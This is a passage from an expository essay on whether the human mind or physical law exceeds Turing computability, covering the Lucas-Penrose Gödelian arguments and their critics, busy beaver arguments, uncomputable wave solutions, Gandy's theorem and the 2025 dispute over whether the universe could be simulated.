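2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
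3. A human being can see that G(F) is true. (This is the disputed step, because it requires knowing that F is consistent.)
4. A human being can therefore do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas allows the machine a random element, such as a counter of radioactive decays, as long as the element only chooses between steps the rules permit. Looking back later in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he admits that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but says that Gödel's offered something more.

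An obvious response is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but this produces a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of a discussion in which Turing took part, records a better response. The mathematician Max Newman told the philosopher Michael Polanyi that Gödel sentences come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. Lucas replies that a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences by a rule still corresponds to one formal system, which has another Gödel sentence outside the infinite series.

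That reply is correct, but the human also has to keep going. A further sentence follows the whole infinite series, then another infinite series, and so on through stages that mathematicians count with infinite numbers called ordinals. No program can recognise all the correct descriptions of these stages, and nobody has shown that people can. The philosopher David Lewis similarly objected in 1969 that Lucas had given no reason to think anyone can recognise every truth this process would generate. Lucas answered that a single truth beyond the machine's reach would be enough.

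Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, proposes a specific machine and Lucas finds its flaw. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf points out in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted as Benacerraf 2003) that winning this game would not prove much, because the mechanist is only human and may be unable to devise anything but fairly simple machines. Lucas could find a flaw in all of those and still be a more complicated machine.

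### Knowing that the system is consistent

Someone who doesn't know whether F is consistent knows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F proves this conditional as well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

Mathematicians can prove that familiar systems are consistent by using stronger ones. In second-order arithmetic, for example, they can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. They can then prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic in a still stronger system, and so on. At each stage, however, they are judging a system whose axioms they already understand and accept. Lucas's argument requires them to judge a system that contains everything they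 could ever prove, which might look nothing like a list of sensible axioms.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a system is consistent. His example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample. If there were a counterexample, Peano arithmetic could verify it, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. So the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Any undecided statement of the same form would work too. Knowing whether every formal system is consistent would require solving the halting problem, so an argument that starts by crediting people with this knowledge assumes its conclusion, that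 minds outrun machines.

Lucas accepts that nobody can prove absolutely that human reasoning is consistent, but he thinks it is reasonable to assert that it is. He argues that people make mistakes but withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people will not assert just anything. Lucas adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

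Putnam had suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, and these considerations don't rule that out. A contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time. Lucas acknowledges that mathematicians used early set theory before discovering that it was inconsistent. A machine could also have a rule for limiting the damage from a contradiction. If it proved both a statement and its negation, for example, it could reject whichever had the longer proof. Lucas calls such a rule arbitrary and irrational. It may well be, but that doesn't show that no brain follows one. Even if we have to assume that we are consistent in order to think, that assumption could be false.

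Benacerraf also asks in what sense Lucas can "prove" G(F) when the machine, which he names Maud, cannot. If an informal argument is enough, Maud can go through Gödel's argument too. If a proof in some stronger formal system is required, Maud can verify that the stronger system proves G(F). Lucas needs a third sense, in which a person can prove something without reference to any formal system and can prove only truths.

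Benacerraf grants this sense and derives a contradiction from three assumptions about some machine W:

- I can prove that W contains elementary arithmetic.
- I can prove that I can prove everything W proves.
- W can prove everything that follows logically from what I can prove.

One of these must be false, but not necessarily the last. I could be a Turing machine whose program is so complicated that I can't find out which machine I am. Even if someone showed me the program, I couldn't prove that all its results were within my own powers. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated machine. Their help might overcome the complexity, but it wouldn't show that the machine was consistent.

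The philosopher C. H. Whiteley found a similar limit on people in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it. Few would conclude that Lucas has a weaker kind of mind than the rest of us.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had answered this kind of argument before Lucas made it. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer, he considered the objection that no machine can separate the provable formulas of certain systems from the unprovable ones. A machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing replied that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". We forgive mathematicians the blunders they make when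 they try new methods, and if we allow the machine occasional wrong answers too, the theorems no longer limit how intelligent it can be.

In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that works perfectly prints something false. A program that generalizes from limited evidence will make errors of conclusion. Turing also observes that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of the limits on machines. He adds that a person who catches out one machine has won a "petty triumph" over that machine, and a cleverer one may exist. Lucas had a fair answer to this last point, because a mechanist has to claim that some single machine matches the mind, and one failure is enough to refute that claim.

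Lucas's answer about mistakes is weaker. He holds that the theorem would still apply to a machine that made mistakes but corrected them. But a machine could start by accepting the statement "F is consistent" for every formal system F, then search all the systems for contradictions and withdraw the statement for any system where it finds one. The search eventually finds a contradiction in every inconsistent system and never finds one in a consistent system, so the machine ends up with the right verdict on each. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both analysed machines of this kind in 1965.

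This doesn't contradict Gödel or Turing, because nobody can tell at any given moment which of the machine's verdicts are final. No program can list exactly the verdicts that the machine will never withdraw, so they are not the theorems of a formal system, and Lucas can't use Gödel's theorem against them in the usual way. People's confidence in set theory is somewhat like these verdicts, because it rests partly on a century of work on the modern axioms that has not produced a contradiction.

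### Penrose's arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose revived the argument in a form that used Turing's theorem. In outline:

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish that programs never halt by following some procedure A, and that A is sound, meaning that its verdicts are always correct.
2. From A, one can construct a program *k* that applies A to the question of whether *k* itself halts. If A returns the verdict "never halts", *k* halts.
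3. That verdict would be wrong, so A never returns it, and *k* never halts.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *k* never halts, although A cannot establish it. (This is the disputed step, because it requires knowing that A is sound.)
5. Mathematicians therefore do not follow A.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concludes more carefully that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Nearly everyone accepts this, but it leaves open whether they use one that they could not know to be sound. Penrose argues that they do not, because any formal system behind human reasoning would consist of axioms that mathematicians find obviously true and rules that they find obviously valid, so they could see that the whole system was sound.

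Chalmers's *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) objects that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. Brain science might one day reveal which program it is. That information would come from outside the system, however, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from learning about itself that way.

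*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed. It does not require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. Chalmers summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning, or in short, that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound. (This is the disputed step.) On the supposition, then, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
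3. I can therefore see that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But on the supposition I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F and I am using the statement that I am F.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same holds for any other system.

The argument shows only that I can't know that I am the formal system F. Even that would be a striking result, since it would mean that nobody could discover scientifically which formal system they were.

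Chalmers, drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, traces the contradiction to my certainty that I am sound. His argument concerns a reasoner that knows some arithmetic, draws simple logical inferences, is aware of what it believes, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. The reasoner can construct an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". It can work out that believing the sentence would make its beliefs inconsistent. Since it is certain that they are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so the reasoner now believes it, and its beliefs are inconsistent. The argument doesn't assume that the reasoner is computable, so I can't remove the contradiction by denying that I am a machine, but I can remove it by giving up the certainty. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know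 it beyond all doubt.

Other critics doubted that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards, and he claimed soundness only for statements that they hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found this notion too vague, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This restriction also doesn't answer Chalmers, whose argument applies to the unassailable beliefs. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of the book, the logician Solomon Feferman pointed out technical mistakes in its treatment of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose replied in 1996.

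Penrose took the argument to mean that no computer could attain a human mathematician's understanding, and proposed that new physics in the brain explains the difference. The poor record of computers in original mathematics once gave this view some informal support. Most of that support disappeared in 2026, when AI systems found proofs for long-open problems and proof-checking programs verified several of the proofs. These results don't affect the formal argument, which concerns everything that an idealised mathematician or machine could ever prove. A consistent theorem-proving machine still has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, however many famous problems it solves, and its successes don't show whether people can do better.

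### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more careful than those who later used the theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he claimed to have established only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

Let K be everything an idealised human mathematician could ever prove, and assume that K contains only truths. Suppose that some machine's output F is exactly K. By the incompleteness theorem, F omits some truth of arithmetic, so K omits it too. K can't contain the negation of that truth either, because the negation is false. So if a machine matches the idealised mind, there is a problem that the mind can never solve.

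Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He hoped that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine.

Koellner examines how far the argument can go in a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and K. The axioms for K say that the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, knows whatever follows from what it knows by simple inference, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Koellner makes these strong assumptions because if the argument fails with them, it also fails with weaker ones. The main results are due to the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson.

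| Statement about the idealised mind | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Either no machine matches it, or some truths are beyond it | Provable |
| There is a particular machine that it knows it matches | Refutable |
| Some machine matches it | Consistent with the axioms |
| It knows that some machine matches it, but not which one | Consistent with the axioms |

Gödel was therefore right, at least given these axioms, to call the disjunction a mathematically established fact. The axioms are consistent with the mind being a machine, so no argument that relies on them alone can show that it isn't one. They are also consistent with the mind not being a machine. If the idealised mind knew every truth of arithmetic, all the axioms would hold and no machine would match it. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused the claim that there is no machine which I can know myself to be, which follows from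 the axioms, with the claim that there is no machine which I am, which doesn't.

Penrose's new argument needs more than EAT provides, because it uses a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Such notions can lead to paradox, since they allow sentences like "this sentence is not true". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) sets out a system called DTK that handles them, and proves Gödel's disjunction there too. Koellner had already examined Penrose's case in a chapter of a book on the disjunction. According to a review of the book by the Mathematical Association of America, Koellner finds Penrose's arguments inadequate, and the main difficulty is the idea of an idealised mind. Most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A mind that knows them all is very unlike a human one,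 and it isn't clear what facts about people would settle what else it could prove.

Some have tried to do without the assumption of consistency. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, imagines a man in a room with a computer. An experimenter tells him that a certain program predicts everything he says, gives him a copy of it and asks him for a whole number. He runs the program on this same question and waits a while. If it outputs a number, he answers with that number plus two. If it is still running, he says "8". The experimenter can secretly speed up the computer so that any prediction arrives in time, and Savelyev concludes that no program predicts the man.

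A laptop could follow the man's strategy, which involves only running a program for a limited time and changing the result, so if the argument worked, it would show that a laptop exceeds Turing computability. The argument fails because speeding up the computer changes the man's situation. A prediction of what he says when no number appears on the screen doesn't apply once a number appears.

### Busy beavers

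In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues based a new Gödelian argument on the busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó had introduced in 1962. Among the two-symbol Turing machines with *n* states that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes S(*n*) steps. S is uncomputable, because a program that could compute it could also decide whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape. It would run the machine for S(*n*) steps, and if the machine had not halted by then, it never would. Bringsjord and colleagues used another version of Radó's function, which counts the marks left on the tape and is uncomputable for similar reasons.

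| States | S(*n*) | How people established it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | By hand |
| 2 | 6 | By hand |
| 3 | 21 | By computer, with about 40 machines left to check by hand (1965) |
| 4 | 107 | By computer and by hand (1983) |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | By an online collaboration, with a computer-checked proof (2024) |
| 6 | Not known in mid-2025 | |

The argument of Bringsjord and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

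1. If people are Turing machines, there is some number of states beyond which they can never determine the busy beaver value.
2. If people have determined the value for *n* states, they will eventually determine it for *n* + 1. (This is the disputed step.)
3. People have determined the first few values, so they can determine all of them.
4. People are therefore not Turing machines.

The case for the second premise is that people have managed each step so far by inventing new methods. But the work that produced the fifth value does not look like a general ability to decide halting. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. In 2024 the bbchallenge collaboration, a group of mostly amateur researchers, proved that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. They wrote programs that recognise common ways of running forever,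 such as repeating a pattern while moving steadily along the tape. A few harder machines needed individual proofs. The final proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and Coq, a program that checks every logical step, verified it. A Turing machine could have done all of this work, since a program that lists the proofs of a standard formal system would eventually reach this one.

There are more than 3,000 times as many six-state machines as five-state ones, and some are much harder to decide. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys showed that one six-state machine halts after more steps than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Another, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as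 even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but in mid-2025 nobody could prove it.

For machines with more states, the second premise runs into the same difficulty as Lucas's argument. Following work by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson in 2016, researchers have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if ZFC, the standard system of axioms for set theory, contains a contradiction. Anyone who could prove the value of S(750) could run this machine for that many steps and find out whether ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so people would need a stronger system and a reason to trust it. Larger machines search for contradictions in that system, and so on without end. The premise that people will always get from one value to the next therefore assumes that they can recognise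 the consistency of ever stronger systems.

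## Are the known laws of physics computable?

A brain is a physical system, so if a Turing machine could calculate the behaviour of every physical system, it could calculate the behaviour of a brain, regardless of what mathematicians can prove. Whether a Turing machine could do this depends on the laws of physics. A law is computable if computable starting conditions always lead to computable later states, meaning that some program can calculate each later state to any desired accuracy.

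*On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) gives the example of a capacitor discharging through a resistor. If it starts at one volt, its voltage after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/*RC*), where *R* is the resistance and *C* the capacitance. When *R*, *C* and *t* are fractions and *t* is greater than zero, the voltage is not a fraction, so no program can finish writing out its decimal digits. But a program can calculate the voltage as closely as anyone likes. If *RC* is one second, the voltage after one second is 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 and so on. The error after any number of terms is smaller than the next term, so after ten terms it is less than three ten-millionths of a volt.

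We need to know how large the error is. Suppose a program runs all numbered programs in parallel and adds 2^−*p* to a total whenever program number *p* halts. The total rises towards a definite number, which we can call the halting number. Its *p*th binary digit is 1 if program *p* halts and 0 if it doesn't, so it is uncomputable. Nobody can calculate how close the total is to the halting number at any stage, because a program with a low number might still halt.

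A law can determine the future without being computable. The book chapter *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* raises the question of whether a deterministic world must work by mechanical rules. It need not, because a law of nature could make a lamp flash in the *n*th second if the *n*th program halts, and stay dark otherwise. The law would fully determine the lamp's behavior, but no program could correctly predict that behavior in every second.

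*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and that some versions may be true and others false. Models of computation based on colliding billiard balls and on quantum circuits compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Quantum computers are probably much faster at some tasks, but computability doesn't depend on speed. A classical computer may need 2^300 numbers to describe 300 two-state quantum particles, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the calculation is still computable.

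### The claims of Wolfram and Deutsch

Wolfram and Deutsch each proposed a version of the bold physical thesis in 1985. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram observes that physical theories describe processes as calculations on initial data. One can always find out what a system does by simulating every step, and much of theoretical physics is a search for shortcuts. He concludes that universal computers can simulate any physical system, but this assumes that the laws of physics are algorithms, which is the point at issue.

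Deutsch's stricter principle requires that a universal machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch noted in 1985 that a Turing machine cannot meet this requirement in classical physics. The possible states of a classical system form a continuum, but there are only countably many finite inputs, so most states of even a simple system like the discharging capacitor cannot be described exactly to the machine.

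Deutsch kept the principle but replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer. This changes what counts as a perfect simulation, but not which functions are computable, since a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's outputs to any desired accuracy. Simulation to any desired accuracy is a weaker requirement than perfect simulation, but it is enough for the question about brains.

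### A wave with an uncomputable height

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found two cases in which computable data lead to uncomputable results. In 1979 they constructed a computable differential equation that has no computable solution. But the equation has many solutions from the same starting state, so it doesn't determine what happens. If an equation of that kind has only one solution, the solution is computable.

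Their later example is harder to dismiss. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, proved that computability can fail for the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, which has a unique solution:

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*²

Here *u* is the height of the wave at a point (for sound, the excess air pressure), and the wave's speed is 1 in the units used. The initial heights are a computable function of position, but the heights at a later time are not.

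Boche and Pohl describe a version in which the wave starts from rest and is the same in all directions. At the start, the height at distance *r* from the centre is *q*(*r*), which is zero except between *r* = π and *r* = 3π. The disturbance travels inwards and outwards, and the part that starts at distance *t* reaches the centre at time *t*. The height at the centre is then

*u*(*t*, 0) = *q*(*t*) + *t* *q*′(*t*),

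where *q*′ is the slope of *q*. The height at the centre therefore depends on how steep the wave was at the start, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope. The following construction is a simplified form of theirs.

1. For each program *p* that halts, let *s* be the number of steps it takes. Add to *q* the ripple 2^−*p* × 2^−*s* × sin(2^*s*(*r* − 2π)), faded out smoothly before it reaches π or 3π.
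2. To calculate *q* with an error below 2^−*k*, run the first *k* + 1 programs for *k* + 1 steps each and add the ripples of those that have halted. All the missing ripples together are lower than 2^−*k*. So *q* is computable.
3. At *r* = 2π, each ripple has height zero and slope 2^−*p*. The slope of *q* there is the sum of 2^−*p* over all programs that halt, which is the halting number.
4. At time 2π, the height at the centre is therefore 2π times the halting number, which no program can compute.

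Boche and Pohl also prove that no program can detect every case where the height at the centre is uncomputable, or every case where it is computable. In 1997 Pour-El and Ning Zhong constructed computable initial data for which the solution is nowhere computable.

Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a discussion on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, asked whether anyone could use the theorem to design a "wave computer" that beats the Turing machine. This would be extremely difficult because the initial wave contains arbitrarily fine ripples. If the unit of length is a metre, a program that halts after 100 steps contributes a ripple with a wavelength of about 5 × 10^−30 metres, hundreds of trillions of times smaller than a proton. Air has no such ripples, and the wave equation describes air only at much larger scales. If we remove every ripple below some fixed wavelength, only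 programs that halt within a fixed number of steps contribute, and the height at the centre becomes computable.

The result also depends on how one measures the difference between two waves. Pour-El and Richards counted two initial waves as close if their heights were nearly equal everywhere. But a ripple only 2^−100 high can be as steep as one a metre high, and when it converges on the centre from all sides, the height of the peak there depends on the ripple's slope. Knowing the initial heights to any finite accuracy, even 2^−100, therefore does not limit the error at the centre.

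Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that including the slopes in the initial data removes the difficulty. Given a program that approximates both the heights and the slopes at the start, a Turing machine can calculate the heights at any later time to any accuracy. They also proved that wave motion is computable in Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two waves depends on averages of the squares of their differences in height and slope. This distance is closely related to the energy of the difference between the waves, and because the wave equation conserves energy, the energy of an error does not grow. The initial wave in the construction above is uncomputable by such measures, so the example no longer shows computable data producing an uncomputable result.

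A more general theorem by Pour-El and Richards explains the contrast. For the linear operations they studied, an operation preserves computability if it can magnify differences only by a limited factor. Otherwise, it can turn computable data into uncomputable results. By the usual measure, the Schrödinger equation doesn't magnify the difference between two quantum states. *non-computable waves* also reports Zhong's proof that the evolution of a single quantum particle is computable. nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, lists proofs for both the wave equation and the Schrödinger equation.

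Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether the initial conditions that Pour-El and Richards used are physically possible. But Weihrauch and Zhong's work leaves little reason to expect uncomputable waves in nature, since measuring waves by their energy makes better physical sense than measuring them by height alone.

### Gandy's theorem

The results above concern particular equations, but in 1980 the logician Robin Gandy tried to derive computability from very general facts about machines. Turing's analysis of how a human clerk computes did not apply to all machines, because a clerk writes one symbol at a time, while a machine may change any number of parts at once.

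Gandy assumed that a machine's smallest parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size and that no influence travels faster than light. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, summarise the four principles roughly as follows:

- **Description.** One can describe each state of the machine as a structure built from parts, and a fixed rule takes each state to the next.
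- **Limited depth.** Parts may contain parts, which contain further parts, but each machine has a fixed limit on how deep this nesting goes.
- **Limited variety.** Each machine is put together from a limited number of types of basic part.
- **Local causation.** The next state of each part depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Gandy proved that a machine that satisfies all four can compute only what a Turing machine can. John Conway's Game of Life, invented in 1970, is a simple example of such a machine. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Nine cells have 2^9, or 512, possible patterns, so the whole law fits in a finite table. A Turing machine can go through the grid cell by cell and apply the table, however many cells the game updates at once.

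Gandy's argument depends mostly on local causation. Without it, a part could respond in one step to infinitely many others, for example by turning on exactly when at least one cell in an infinite row is on. Gandy therefore excluded certain Newtonian machines, which have rigid rods of any length and messengers of unlimited speed.

The theorem does not cover analog devices, and it does not directly cover machines that use chance or whose parts have no common clock. Copeland and colleagues also find a hidden assumption that each state follows from the one immediately before it. A computer that uses a black hole to receive the result of an endless calculation would violate this assumption, because an endless calculation has no last step for the result to follow from.

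Quantum systems need separate treatment because entangled parts have no complete states of their own. In 2012 the computer scientists Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem. They kept the limit on the speed of influences, but replaced his limit on parts with the assumption that a finite region has only finitely many perfectly distinguishable quantum states. With some further assumptions, such as that the laws are the same everywhere, they showed that the system's evolution is computable.

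Both theorems reduce a law to a finite rule. But in quantum theory such a rule contains numerical constants, and a constant can have infinitely many digits. If the strength of some force were the halting number, the rule would be short to state, but no program could carry it out to arbitrary accuracy. We must therefore also assume that the constants are computable. This assumption is mild, because nothing suggests that the constants of nature encode the answers to mathematical problems.

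### How much information a brain can hold

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein gave a reason in 1981 to believe that a finite region holds only finitely much information. If a small object could hold too much, then dropping it into a black hole would lower the total entropy of the universe, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein concluded that an object with total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* contains at most

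*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For an object of mass *m*, the energy is *mc*², and the limit becomes about 2.58 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius, multiplied together. A brain of 1.5 kilograms with a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres would fill a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Its limit is 2.58 × 10^43 × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

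This is more than 10^27 times the highest estimate of the brain's storage that Turing cited. The formula counts the energy in the mass of every atom, as if the brain could use all of it to store information, so the result is an upper limit on the brain's memory, not an estimate of it.

The bound supports Arrighi and Dowek's assumption that a finite region has finitely many distinguishable states. It also implies that a brain cut off from the world could not store an unlimited list of answers, such as which programs halt. But it doesn't imply that the brain is digital, because a quantum system with only two distinguishable states can be in any of a continuum of mixtures of them, much as a two-sided coin can have any bias.

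The bound also does not imply that the law governing the brain is computable. The figure of 2.6 × 10^42 bits limits how many states can be told apart, but does not determine how one state leads to another. For example, the probability of a transition between two states might be uncomputable. Furthermore, the bound applies only to the brain itself, while the idealised brain in dispute has unlimited paper, which adds storage outside the skull.

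### Undecidable questions about computable systems

Undecidable questions arise easily in physics even where the laws are computable, because any theory that allows someone to build a Turing machine has a halting problem. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes this kind of uncomputability as routine and hardly a case of physics going beyond computable mathematics, since a program can still calculate the system's state at any given time.

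A well-known example concerns the spectral gap, which helps to determine a material's properties. The particles in a material have a lowest possible total energy. The material is "gapped" if the next possible energy lies a definite distance above the lowest, and "gapless" if the possible energies continue upwards without a break. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of how neighbouring particles interact and always determine whether the material is gapped or gapless.

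"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" encodes the halting problem in a flat lattice of particles. For each program, it describes interactions between the particles that make the lattice gapped or gapless depending on whether the program halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any such lattice is gapped would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem concerns lattices of unlimited size. A program can calculate the energy levels of any finite lattice to any accuracy, because the calculation uses a finite table of numbers. But a lattice that looks gapless at every size anyone has tried may become gapped at a larger size, and no algorithm can calculate that size in general.

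The result is strong evidence against the total thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system. Copeland and colleagues note, however, that the lattices are highly artificial and may not correspond to any real material. They also take the result as a sign that a hypercomputing brain might be consistent with existing quantum mechanics. This sign is weak, because a real piece of material has a fixed size and computable energy levels. Someone using such materials as a halting oracle would have to study ever larger samples without knowing when to stop, just as someone running a program to see whether it halts doesn't know how long to wait.

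### The claim that nobody could simulate the universe

The distinction between an undecidable question and an uncomputable process was at the centre of a dispute that began in 2025. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argued that no algorithm could produce the universe, and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation. In outline:

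1. A purely algorithmic theory of everything would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms, including enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
2. Such a system leaves some truths unproved.
3. Some of these truths are physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of particular black holes. (This step is disputed.)
4. No algorithm can account for all physical facts, so none can simulate the universe. (This step is disputed too.)

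They propose to complete the theory with an external "truth predicate", a source of truths that no program can list. They also rely on theorems by the logician Alfred Tarski on defining truth within a formal system and by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replied that running a simulation doesn't require proving anything. The Game of Life raises undecidable questions, such as whether a given pattern will ever settle down, but a laptop can run it. The computer applies the rules to the present grid to obtain the next one, which doesn't require working out whether the pattern will settle. Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and Redden found no evidence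 of one.

*Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a longer online reply, makes the same distinction and also attacks the third step. Gödel's theorem supplies a specially constructed sentence about whole numbers, but the microscopic state of a black hole is an arrangement of matter or spacetime. Faizal and colleagues do not explain how a measurement on the black hole could reveal whether the sentence is true, which they would need to do to connect the two. The reply also objects that a truth predicate no program can list is an oracle with a different name.

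The original paper has a similar gap in its discussion of thermalisation, the process by which a system of many particles settles into equilibrium. Because no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it will thermalise, Faizal and colleagues infer that the emergence of ordinary spacetime must include steps beyond algorithmic control. But a gas can reach equilibrium even if no one has a method for predicting whether every possible gas will.

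The paper also misstates Chaitin's theorem as implying that a formal system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. A system that includes arithmetic can prove that a number equals itself even if the number has a billion patternless digits. But it can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit.

Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, was more sympathetic and called the paper an important contribution. Khan mainly asked Faizal and colleagues to make clear that the non-algorithmic understanding they described belongs to nature and is not a human ability. In a published reply, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed and pointed out that the usual objection to Lucas and Penrose, that human reasoning may be inconsistent, does not apply to their argument, because physical reality can't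 be inconsistent.

This clarification does not answer Redden. A world such as the Game of Life can be consistent and follow computable rules at every step while some truths about it have no proof in a given formal system. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything*, say the paper is a useful reminder of how deep undecidability goes, but argue that an appeal to non-algorithmic understanding is no longer physics. The simulation argument fails, and even if it succeeded, it wouldn't show that a human brain has access to any of the unprovable truths.

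### An argument from computable laws

Computable laws alone do not rule out hypercomputation, but they do when combined with certain other premises. A contributor to *Can somebody explain this to me?* gives four that are jointly sufficient:

1. The laws of physics are computable.
2. The laws are complete, so they cover everything that happens.
3. There is a moment, or more precisely a slice through spacetime, at which the state of the universe determines its state everywhere else. Physicists call such a spacetime "globally hyperbolic".
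4. Knowing that state to finite accuracy is enough to calculate what happens accurately.

Suppose that some universe with these laws contained a device that solved the halting problem. A Turing machine could start from a finite description of that universe, including the device and the question put to it, and calculate the device's answer. The Turing machine would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. (Strictly, a program must also be able to calculate how much accuracy each question requires, or the simulation would not know when it had enough digits.)

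Penrose denies the first premise. According to Copeland and colleagues, he expects a new theory that goes beyond present quantum mechanics and involves uncomputable effects in the brain. His view is compatible with every known law being computable, since he thinks the known laws are incomplete.

Lucas rejects the second premise, holding that no scientific enquiry can fully describe the human mind. Gödel described the brain as "a computing machine connected with a spirit". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies that anyone can model mathematically what people experience as their minds, and concludes that Deutsch's principle is irrelevant. If mental processes have physical effects that no mathematical law describes, the argument from physics fails. But this position needs evidence of such effects, and difficulty in describing experience with equations is not evidence that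 neurons depart from the equations that describe other matter.

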